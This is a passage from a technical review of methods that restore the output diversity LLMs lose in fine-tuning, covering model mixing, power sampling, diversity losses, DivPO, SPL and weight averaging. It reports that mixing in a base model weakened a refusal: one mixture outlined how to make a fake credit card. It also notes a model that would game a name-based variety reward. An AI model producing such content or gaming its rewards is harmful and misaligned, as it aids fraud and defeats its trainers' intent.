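2. For each remaining token, software computes $\gamma \log p_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{base}}$.
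3. Software turns these scores into probabilities, samples a token and adds it to the text that both models read.

The base model can change the relative odds of tokens that are already likely under the tuned model, but it cannot add tokens to that set. When the researchers averaged the two models' predictions before cutting off unlikely tokens, variety rose more, but the text was often poor.

The researchers tested the method on 53 story prompts from Reddit with five pairs of models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using $\gamma = 0.5$ and 50 stories per prompt. Variety in both wording and meaning rose in four of the five tuned models, by amounts they call modest. In the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, variety within each prompt did not improve, and variety in wording fell. That model had lost the least variety in fine-tuning, so there may have been less to recover. Quality held steady or rose slightly,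 as measured by how many generated stories fell in the region of embedding space that human stories occupied.

No human raters judged the stories. Each of the 50 samples also started from a different 20-token opening by a human writer, so the experiment doesn't test repeated answers to an identical prompt. (The paper suggests that a higher $\gamma$ would increase diversity, but in its own formula a higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the tuned model.)

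### Switching between the models

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BACo, which uses a simple rule to choose whether the base or the tuned model writes each word, instead of averaging the two. In the best version, the tuned model writes punctuation and formatting. For other words, the base model takes over if its most probable token has a probability below a threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

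Three further rules keep the text coherent. The tuned model always writes the first token, generation can switch between models only at word boundaries, and the text can end only where the tuned model's most probable token is the end marker.

The difference between averaging and switching matters most for answers that the tuned model almost never gives. The table uses the earlier example of the invented jokes, where the tuned model gives each alternative a one-in-a-billion chance. Its figures are based on the assumptions that averaging uses equal weights, the switching threshold is 0.5, and the choice of joke comes after the first token.

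| Answer | Base model | Averaged logits | Conformative decoding | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 40% | almost 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Joke B | 25% | 1 in 40,000 | never | 25% |
| Joke C | 20% | 1 in 45,000 | never | 20% |
| Joke D | 10% | 1 in 63,000 | never | 10% |
| Garbled text | 5% | 1 in 89,000 | never | 5% |

Averaging the base and tuned models' logits in effect multiplies their probabilities, so an answer stays rare if either model gives it a near-zero probability. Switching from the tuned model to the base model during generation fully restores the jokes that fine-tuning had removed, but it also brings back the base model's garbled text. Switching can't help with one-token answers, such as survey responses, because the tuned model writes the first token.

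Wang and colleagues tested BACo on general requests, chatbot conversations and stories, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They varied each method's main setting, plotted diversity against quality, and measured the area under the curve. BACo's best version averaged 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the tuned model at different temperatures, 0.10 for the base model, and 0.26 for an earlier method in which the tuned model inserts selected words into the base model's text. They also compared BACo with paraphrasing prompts and with asking for several answers in one conversation, but not with verbalized sampling.

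The gain seems to come more from using the base model than from the rule for switching between models. On general requests, choosing between the models at random scored 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the probability threshold alone and 0.47 for the threshold with the punctuation rule. Random switching came close to the best version even on measures of meaning (0.41 against 0.45), though it did badly on one of them. Replacing the base model with a second tuned model did not supply the missing variety and reduced the area to 0.01.

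Four expert annotators found BACo's answers more varied than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on general requests and 64% on conversations. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality, at 4.0 against 2.8 out of 5 on general requests. This is surprising because a reward model had scored the two about equally, at 5.9. The tuned model had scored 7.6 at default settings in a preliminary test on conversations, so the annotators may have seen answers it generated at a raised temperature. If so, their ratings don't show that BACo matches the tuned model at its best.

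A test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 suggests a smaller benefit. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, with quality matched, 15% of BACo's answer pairs had an embedding similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. Most of BACo's pairs still scored 0.6 or higher, although pairs with different ideas often score around 0.7.

Mixing the models within each answer can also achieve more than pooling their separate answers, which Ziaei did with simulated survey respondents. The decoder in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which takes about 4% of its tokens from the model trained with reinforcement learning, solved 67.5% of 120 competition problems within 256 attempts. The trained model alone solved 61.4%, and a pool of complete answers from both models, weighted to match the decoder's first-attempt accuracy, solved about 61%. The comparison is based on the number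 of attempts and ignores computing time, although the decoder runs both models at every token.

### What the second model costs

All these methods need the base model's weights and the next-token probabilities of both models, which rules out most commercial chatbots. In Wang and colleagues' timings on one graphics processor, BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer and 29.2 GiB of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15.1 GiB for the tuned model alone. It was still faster than asking for answers one after another in the same conversation, which took 90.5 seconds each. BACo also tends to stop too early at settings that favour the base model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids running two models by training a single model to imitate their averaged distribution, but this moves the repair from decoding to training.

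A more serious problem is that the base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Liu and colleagues give an example using Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, and its SFT version. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the SFT model gave instructions, while the fully trained model warned against it. With $\lambda = 1/6$, the mixture's response included a statement that it did not condone crime, followed by a general overview of how to make a fake card. In another task, rewriting arguments without adding anything, a low $\lambda$ also brought back invented content.

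These are single examples, and the reference model had already been through SFT, so a true base model might do worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that extra diversity could amplify harmful output and recommend content filters. They do not report how often BACo refuses harmful requests. Generating the first token with the tuned model may preserve some refusals, but the base model can take over at the next word.

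### Getting quality from the base model alone

Combining models assumes that the tuned model is needed for quality. Karan and Du challenge this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing better answers from the base model without training it. Their method, power sampling, aims at the base model's distribution over whole answers raised to the fourth power, which strongly favours answers the base model already considers likely. It cannot compute that distribution directly, so it revises a draft repeatedly:

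1. The model extends the draft by 192 tokens.
2. Software picks a random position in the draft, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. Software accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities under the target distribution, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one.
4. After ten such attempts, the method moves on to the next 192 tokens.

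The acceptance rule is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. With enough attempts, the drafts would follow the target distribution exactly. Ten attempts only approximate it and require about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

The table gives accuracy on the first attempt. The Qwen2.5 results come from Karan and Du, and the Qwen3 results from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition problems, and AIME is harder.

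| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Lower temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | not tested | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | not tested | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | not tested | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

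On the older model, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training had not covered. But lowering the temperature alone provided about three quarters of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling. On the newer model, power sampling provided less than a fifth of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and no consistent gain on AIME. More of its long answers became repetitive (13.1%, up from 6.7%) or never reached a final answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%).

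This method therefore achieves part of the quality gain without tuning, but misses most of it on hard problems. Forcing Qwen3-4B-Base to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, is much simpler and did better on hard problems. It raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. It still depends partly on tuning, because the word comes from the trained model.

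Karan and Du also claim that power sampling avoids the loss of diversity. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than the trained model's for every $k$ above 1 and matched the base model's at large $k$. These results show that power sampling did not lose the ability to solve problems, but they don't show that its correct solutions varied. In the Qwen3 test, power sampling solved 400 of 500 problems within eight attempts, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

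For jokes or stories, power sampling would cause the collapse that a user wants to avoid. Its target distribution is the "sharpened" column in the first section's example, which nearly eliminates the garbled text but also doubles joke A's share.

### Damping repetition inside the model

Other researchers alter the model's internal activity instead of adjusting its output probabilities directly. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) introduces Reinforced Mode Regulation for texts that get stuck repeating themselves as they grow longer. When a model writes, its attention layers store a list of numbers, called a value vector, for every earlier token, and use this store (the value cache) to predict the next one. The researchers found that as a text starts to loop, a single persistent direction increasingly dominates these vectors.

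To find such directions, $u$, their method solves

$$\Sigma_\Delta u = \lambda\, \Sigma u$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the value vectors vary and $\Sigma_\Delta$ how each one varies together with the next. Here $\lambda$ measures persistence. Near 1, the vectors barely change along that direction from one token to the next. Whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.8, the method removes up to 70% of the vectors' component in that direction, with weaker damping for older tokens. Directions that change faster, which may carry the topic and style, stay as they are.

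In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base continued an article about the philosopher Heidegger for 1,000 tokens. Du and Tanaka-Ishii tracked the model's next-token probabilities through the text and estimated how many independent directions those probabilities moved in. A low number meant the text had collapsed. At temperature 0.7, damping selected directions raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. Damping randomly chosen directions helped less, so the choice of direction matters. AI judges found no clear difference in quality among texts that had not collapsed.

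Du and Tanaka-Ishii use "mode collapse" to mean repetition within one text. They did not test whether the method makes separate answers to one prompt differ. Two instruction-tuned models resisted this collapse slightly better than the base model did, which suggests that fine-tuning is not the cause. The method probably has little effect on variety across samples, because the persistent patterns it damps build up over a long text, while separate stories need to diverge early. The method needs only one model, but it requires access to the value cache and adds some computation.

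### Steering models that talk to each other

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, measured both kinds of variety. They had three copies of a model converse without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds, then ran the conversation again from the start. Within-run diversity is the embedding distance between a later stretch of a conversation and its first ten rounds. Cross-run diversity is the embedding distance between separate conversations at the same stage, so it is more like the variety that distribution collapse removes.

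The conversations' vocabulary kept growing, but their meaning soon stopped moving away from the starting point. Reddit discussions ranged more widely, even when matched to the models' conversations by topic and length. A single model responding to its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the cause isn't simply that the models agree with each other.

The researchers tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times as large but reduced its cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02. Only reinforcement learning for diversity significantly increased cross-run diversity, but it did so by making each conversation degenerate into different nonsense.

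One intervention was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity at one layer during generation. Kong and colleagues used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the other speaker says. Measured sycophancy fell by 58%, but the conversations converged as before.

This is evidence against sycophancy as the main cause, but only weak evidence against steering as a repair. The vector targeted agreeableness, not variety, and the researchers tested it on one model with three conversations per condition, too few to detect a modest improvement. They also found attention heads that copy sequences from earlier in the conversation, and this copying strengthened over time. That fits Du and Tanaka-Ishii's account of a text reinforcing its own history, but such copying can't explain why an assistant tells the same joke in five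 new conversations, which have no shared history.

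## Can the collapse be prevented by training differently?

Researchers have tried changing the fine-tuning loss, the preference pairs, the reward, and the pretraining text. The better methods keep much of the variety that ordinary training removes, with a modest drop in quality. Most studies tested small models and changed one training stage at a time.

### Limiting how far fine-tuning suppresses other answers

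In ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each step lowers the score of every token that the example does not use, in proportion to its probability, and the pressure never stops. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, concentrate this pressure on the model's strongest competing guesses. Their method, GEM, is a game between two distributions, the model $f$ and a controller $q$ that sets how much each token's score falls:

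$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim q}\big[\log f(y') - \log f(y)\big], \qquad \max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q}[\log f(y')] + \beta H(q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of example answers, $H$ is entropy, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The second problem has an exact solution, $q \propto f^{1/\beta}$, a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so GEM needs no second network.

Suppose a training example completes "Time is a" with "river", and the model already gives "river" 90%, "thief" 8% and "weaver" 2%. Cross-entropy lowers the score of "thief" by 0.08 and that of "weaver" by 0.02. GEM with $\beta = 0.7$, the value used in the experiments, lowers them by 0.03 and 0.004. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the most likely token loses score, and training stops once the example's token is the most likely.

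Li and colleagues prove that the game's equilibrium is $f \propto p^{\beta}$. The same distribution minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(f \,\|\, p) - \gamma H(f)$ with $\gamma = 1/\beta - 1$, so GEM follows the data while also rewarding entropy. If 90% of the examples have "river" and 10% have "thief", the trained model gives them probabilities of 82% and 18%. But if every example has "river", GEM only slows the collapse, because 100% raised to a power is still 100%.

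The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with cross-entropy on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with answers from several chatbots. The entropy of the model's output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, the share of programming problems solved within 100 attempts was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with cross-entropy, while accuracy with a single answer was about 33% with both. When a reward model picked the best of 32 chat answers, the win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher with GEM. The paper's introduction gives larger gains, of 8 and 5 points. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six knowledge and reasoning tests by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

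*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko) points out that GEM, at its optimum, gives the same token probabilities as a model that fits the examples perfectly with cross-entropy and is sampled at temperature $1/\beta$, or about 1.4. It adds that real fine-tuning stops long before either method reaches its optimum. Any advantage GEM has over raising the temperature must therefore come from how it changes the model before that point.

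### Losses that reward coverage

Verine and colleagues change how much each token in the training examples counts toward the loss. They judge the result by precision, the share of a model's outputs that resemble real answers, and coverage, the share of real answers that the outputs represent. They show that several existing losses favour precision, and they reverse each one to favour coverage instead.

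Their c-Div loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example token by $Q^{1-\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the token's current probability. With $\alpha = 1.4$, a token at 1% counts 6.3 times as much as usual, and a token at 90% counts 1.04 times as much. The average gradient is zero when $Q \propto P^{1/\alpha}$, where $P$ is the distribution of the data, so this setting trains the model toward almost the same distribution as GEM does. A second loss, TruncR, trains only on the texts to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A third, λ-PR, skips tokens whose probability is already above a threshold and gives little weight to tokens with a probability near zero, since these may be errors in the data.

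TruncR barely raised coverage on Reddit stories, from 8.9 to 9.3 out of 100 in Olmo-1B. The table shows λ-PR's scores on the same stories, also out of 100.

| Model | Precision, cross-entropy | Precision, λ-PR | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, λ-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B | 81.4 | 81.3 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4 | 59.9 | 8.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 | 57.1 | 4.4 | 26.9 |

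Only the smallest model gained coverage without producing a larger share of stories outside the region of real ones. The 8B model's coverage rose sixfold, but the share of its stories outside that region rose from one in six to about four in ten.

Coverage on the programming tasks is again pass@100 minus pass@1, so a drop in first-attempt accuracy makes the results look better than they are. On MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming exercises, c-Div raised Olmo-1B's coverage from 36.6 to 46.1, but first-attempt accuracy fell from 42.0% to 30.1%, and the share of problems solved within 100 attempts fell from 78.6% to 76.2%. Llama-3.1-8B did improve, with that share rising from 47.8% to 51.6%.

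Training for coverage can also make temperature more useful. Raising the temperature of an ordinary model eventually adds far more errors than good answers, as Verine and colleagues' theorem implies. Lowering it usually removes errors but can't bring back missing answers. A developer can therefore train a model to cover too much, then lower the temperature to recover precision.

In the multiplication experiment, models trained with a higher $\alpha$ had a better trade-off once the researchers adjusted the temperature. On MathQA-Python, the ordinary Llama model reached its best coverage at temperature 1, with 6.7% of first attempts correct. The c-Div model reached the same coverage at temperature 0.8, with 8.7% correct. The improvement is modest, and Verine and colleagues found that training was less stable with their losses than with cross-entropy.

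### TOFU compared with the other losses

Klypa and Cherednichenko's TOFU loss is aimed at both of the causes they propose, neglect of rare patterns and forgetting. For an example token with probability $p$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(p, \gamma)\, \beta \log p^{(\beta)}, \qquad g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma - 1} \log p$$

where $p^{(\beta)}$ is the token's probability after sharpening, as in GEM. The factor $g$ comes from focal loss, and training treats it as a fixed weight. With $\gamma = 2$, a token that the model already predicts with 90% probability counts only 0.03 times as much as it otherwise would. A token at 20% counts about 1.2 times as much, and one at 0.1% about the same as before. TOFU therefore puts most of its effort into tokens that are uncommon but not bizarre.

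The researchers compared all the losses on the same data. The table shows Mistral-12B's results on short instructions. Lower overlap means more varied wording.

| Training | Overlap in wording (0–100) | Quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU avoided 73% of the increase in overlap that cross-entropy training caused, and lost 0.2 points of quality. It also gave the most distinct answers on NoveltyBench, so the variety it adds isn't only in wording. λ-PR made the model's outputs far more varied than the base model's but roughly halved their quality, so much of that variety is probably noise.

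In mathematics, TOFU sometimes increased coverage (the share of problems solved at least once in repeated attempts) but reduced reliability. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of GSM8K's school problems at least once after fine-tuning with TOFU, compared with 81.7% after cross-entropy, but its average success rate was 46.8% rather than 60.1%. On Minerva, a harder set, coverage rose from 30.9% to 38.6% and the success rate barely changed. On GSM8K, GEM had a higher success rate than cross-entropy but lower coverage in all three models tested. This result conflicts with GEM's reputation for preserving exploration, at least on easy problems.

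More variety could also mean more unsafe answers, but models that already refused malicious requests did not become more likely to comply with TOFU. Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open what happens when reinforcement learning follows, which matters because later stages can remove variety that SFT preserved, as preference training did in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

### Choosing rare but good answers

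Preference training usually teaches a model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but select the pairs differently. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers whose scores are within a margin $\rho$ of the best form the good group, and those within the same margin of the worst form the bad group. The margin is a percentage of the range between the best and worst scores.
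3. The rarest answer in the good group becomes the chosen one, and the most common answer in the bad group becomes the rejected one.

At $\rho = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. A wider margin allows more variety but lets in weaker answers. Rarity can be measured by probability under the model, word frequency, or another language model's judgment.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. After online DPO, which keeps sampling new answers during training, only 8.5% of the values in 10,000 attempts were distinct. Online DivPO raised this more than sixfold, to 54.1%, and almost all outputs still had the right format. Lanchantin and colleagues report the gain as 45.6%, which is the difference in percentage points.

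This is the easiest possible case because the researchers trained and tested the model on a single prompt. The training reward also depended only on the format, so an invented city scored the same as a real one.

The second test used 1,000 story titles that were not in the training data. Each model was asked 16 times for five words that might appear in a story called "The Eyes of the World". The DPO model gave 31 different words, with "witness" in 11 of its 16 lists, and the DivPO model gave 58. Across all titles, DivPO with a margin of 30% was 74.6% more varied than DPO and scored 6.4% lower for quality.

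This increase is in the diversity of the five-word lists, although the abstract calls it "story diversity". When the original Llama model turned the lists into full paragraphs, sets of 16 stories averaged 814 different words with DivPO's lists, 15% more than the 708 with DPO's. Without any list training, the average was 766. More varied lists therefore led to somewhat more varied vocabulary, but the test did not measure whether the plots differed.

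### A separate weight on entropy

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective instead of the data. The KL penalty is a difference between two terms, the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which keeps the model close to the reference model's habits, and the entropy $H(\pi)$, which keeps it varied. Ordinary training gives both terms the weight $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own weight, $\alpha$:

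$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

which is the ordinary optimum raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$. In the earlier example, 80% of people preferred one of two answers, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ turned odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to one. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduces this to about a thousand to one. Setting it to 1 gives 4 to 1, which matches the population if the reference model favoured neither answer.

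The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers, which is hard to apply when sampling one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues also derive a version of the DPO loss that uses the two weights, so the method needs no separate reward model.

They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and had it write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. At temperature 1.4 its stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code. SPL at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ gave a similar increase in variety with far fewer broken words. Its stories still had flaws, such as one about a doctor with an unconscious sister in which the doctor thinks of a "Brenden" who was never introduced.

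Like any temperature, the new weight leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It can prevent preference training from exaggerating small differences in reward, but a dull answer with a higher reward than an original one still ranks higher. Quality also declined at high settings. The best results came from values between ordinary training and exact proportionality, perhaps because some disagreement between raters is error.

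*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with other divergences and finds that reverse KL gives the best alignment with preferences but the least variety. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximizes entropy subject to a constraint on quality. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) instead makes the model's distribution sharper than DPO does, and gets better pass@k in mathematics. So more entropy is not always better, even for repeated attempts, because sharpening also removes some errors.

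### Rewarding differences between stories

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly, because common algorithms already sample a group of answers to each prompt. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) does this with a two-phase method called DivLM.

The first phase trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction from 150 books. It then restored the model's ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the difference between the weights of Meta's assistant and those of its base model. In the second phase, the model wrote ten stories for each prompt, and a judge model, Gemma-3-12B, labelled them. A story earned a quality reward for following the prompt, reaching an ending and containing no remarks to the user. It could earn a further reward for variety only if it passed at least two of these three checks.

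The variety reward averages four parts. Three are highest when the ten stories are spread evenly over nine genres, three tones and three narrative styles. The fourth falls when a story shares names with the others. The researchers capped how many names counted, because the model would otherwise have raised this score by filling its stories with names.

The table gives results for 100 new prompts. DQO and DDPO are earlier methods that the researchers retrained for comparison. DQO uses reinforcement learning, and DDPO is a diversity-weighted form of DPO.

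| Model | Quality | Variety reward | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| After the first phase | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.174 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 |
| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| Human writers | not measured | not measured | 0.297 |

Scores on the variety reward are weak evidence because DivLM trained on that reward, with the same judge. Embedding distance is better evidence because it wasn't used in training. By that measure, the ordinary assistant's stories were 42% as varied as human ones, and DivLM's were 76% as varied.

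Human raters also preferred DivLM. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave its sets of five stories 3.9 for variety, compared with 3.0 for DDPO and 2.8 for DQO. They did not rate the ordinary assistant. Most of the gain in quality comes from more stories reaching an ending (98%, up from 73%). Stories were limited to 700 tokens, so DivLM may have learned to finish in time rather than to write better.

Both the fiction training and the reinforcement learning contributed. Reinforcement learning alone, applied to the ordinary assistant, raised the variety reward only to 0.45. The choice of reward also mattered. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded only embedding distance, it rose to 0.230, but tones hardly varied more than before and styles varied less.

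The diversity-trained model, DivLM, was far more varied at temperature 0.8 than the ordinary assistant was at 1.2. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 increased the ordinary assistant's embedding distance from 0.116 to 0.138, and DivLM's from 0.215 to 0.236. The experiment didn't test temperatures above 1.2, where the ordinary assistant might have come closer to DivLM, though probably with worse stories.

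### Larger assistants and prompts for diversity

Changes to post-training may matter more as models grow. Springer and colleagues compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger assistants wrote less varied ones. They measured variety as the average entropy of one-word labels for eight features of each story, such as its main character, location and genre.

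Prompting did not close the gap with the base models. The researchers asked the assistants to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write 2, 8 or 32 different stories in one conversation. The second method raised the entropy, but it stayed well below that of the base models. The larger assistants also remained less varied than the smaller ones, except when Llama wrote several stories in one conversation, where size made little difference.

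### Keeping pretraining's choice of topics

Their own method, annotation-anchored training, starts in pretraining. It extends the split between a plan $z$ and the text $y$ that carries it out, which the researchers also use to explain collapse under SFT, to pretraining text:

$$P(y) = \sum_z R(z)\, Q(y \mid z)$$

where $R$ is a very broad mix of plans. Springer and colleagues want a model that keeps this mix and learns only $Q^\star$, the SFT examples' way of turning a plan into an answer:

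$$P^\star_R(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\, Q^\star(y \mid x, z)$$

To separate the two, they write the plan out as text:

1. Before pretraining, another model labels every passage with short tags, such as "topic: family relationships" and "action: departure". The new model trains on the tags and passages in alternation, so it learns to predict plausible tags from the text so far.
2. Before SFT, the same labelling model tags each example answer. The new model sees the prompt, the tags and the answer, but the loss counts only the answer's tokens.
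3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first writes tags and then an answer that fits them. Software hides the tags.

The second step is the anchor. Because the loss leaves out the tags, nothing in the objective pulls the model's choice of plans towards the narrow choice in the SFT data. That choice can still drift, since the same weights produce tags and answers. (In 0.3% of the examples, the loss does include the names of the tags, though not their values, to keep the format stable.)

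The researchers pretrained models of three sizes from scratch, with and without tags, and fine-tuned them on the 939,000 examples of Tulu 3's SFT set. The table shows the entropy of the models' stories.

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Anchored, but answering without tags | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
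| Share of the gap closed by anchoring | 73% | 56% | 85% |

With anchoring, the largest model kept about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT removed, which is the basis for the paper's claim of six times less collapse. The benefit did not grow steadily with model size on stories, although anchored models became more varied with size on two sets of chat prompts.

The fourth row shows that variety depends on how the model generates text as well as how it was trained. When the anchored model skipped the tags, its stories were about as uniform as an ordinary assistant's. Pretraining with tags was also necessary, since anchored SFT on an ordinary base model produced only about as much variety as ordinary SFT.

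Springer and colleagues compared training on examples with few or many topics and narrators. With ordinary SFT, the spread of the model's outputs followed the spread of the examples. With anchored training, it depended on the examples' spread much less, and for narrators hardly at all, as the factorization predicts.

Anchored models' average accuracy on nine benchmarks stayed within about a point and a half of ordinary SFT at every size, and the 2.5B anchored model scored 36.4% on GSM8K, against 35.4% with ordinary SFT. An AI judge found the anchored stories more varied at comparable quality. But models this small write weak stories with either method. One anchored sample describes a world where "humans became less relatable to one another". It is unknown whether the spread of plans would survive preference training, which rewards complete answers and could favour some plans over others.

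### What the methods cost

| Method | What it needs beyond ordinary training | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | almost no extra time or memory | 70B |
| TOFU | a reweighted loss and two settings to choose | 14B |
| c-Div and λ-PR | a reweighted loss and care with unstable training | 8B |
| DivPO | 100 sampled and scored answers for each of 5,000 story titles | 8B |
| SPL | a new training run for each level of variety | 7B (chat tests) |
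| DivLM | a fiction corpus, about 60,000 sampled stories and a judge model | 9B |
| Annotation anchoring | pretraining from scratch on labelled text | 2.5B |

Labelling the pretraining text took Springer and colleagues about three days on eight H100 processors, longer than the two days it took to pretrain their largest model on the same hardware. Developers can reuse the labels for models of any size, so labelling takes less compute relative to pretraining as models grow. The researchers kept the total number of training tokens the same, so the tags also replaced some ordinary text.

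Only GEM was tested at the size where Springer and colleagues found the least varied assistants. A method that works at 8 billion parameters may prevent less of the collapse at 70 billion, where the model fits its fine-tuning data more closely.

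## Can the collapse be undone in the weights of a finished model?

Someone with the weights of both the base model and the tuned model can combine them into one model, for example by averaging the two sets of weights or by restoring some of the tuned model's layers to their base versions. Running the combined model takes no more compute than running the tuned model, whereas mixing the two models token by token requires running both.

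### Averaging the two sets of weights

If $\lambda$ is the tuned model's share, averaging sets every weight to

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Averaging the weights of the base and tuned models would give the same predictions as averaging their logits if the logits changed linearly as the weights moved from base to tuned. Neural networks are not linear, so researchers have to test how an averaged model behaves.

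*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) averaged the weights from before and after preference training to recover abilities that the training had damaged. It found that using a different averaging ratio for each layer could work better than using one ratio for the whole model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested averaging as a remedy for overconfidence and lost variety in models with up to 27 billion parameters. They measured overconfidence by calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

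The table shows some of their results. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The last column is the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions.

| Model | Tuned share | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% (base) | 42% | 0.02 | 19% |
| | 50% | 44% | 0.27 | 48% |
| | 90% | 41% | 0.43 | 76% |
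| | 100% | 40% | 0.53 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% (base) | 33% | 0.06 | 8% |
| | 50% | 36% | 0.05 | 24% |
| | 90% | 38% | 0.06 | 39% |
| | 100% | 38% | 0.19 | 73% |

The equal mixture of the base and tuned Gemma models answered more exam questions correctly than either model alone and had half the tuned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that averaging is not a strict trade-off, and suggest equal shares as a simple default. But the equal mixture followed far fewer instructions than the tuned model. Mixing in only 10% of the base weights hardly affected instruction following in Gemma but cut it by almost half in Llama.

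Calibration on exam questions is only indirect evidence about variety. On NoveltyBench, which counts meaningfully different answers, Hu and colleagues found mixtures of the Gemma-3-12B models that were more varied than the tuned model and still useful. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

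### Putting a block of layers back

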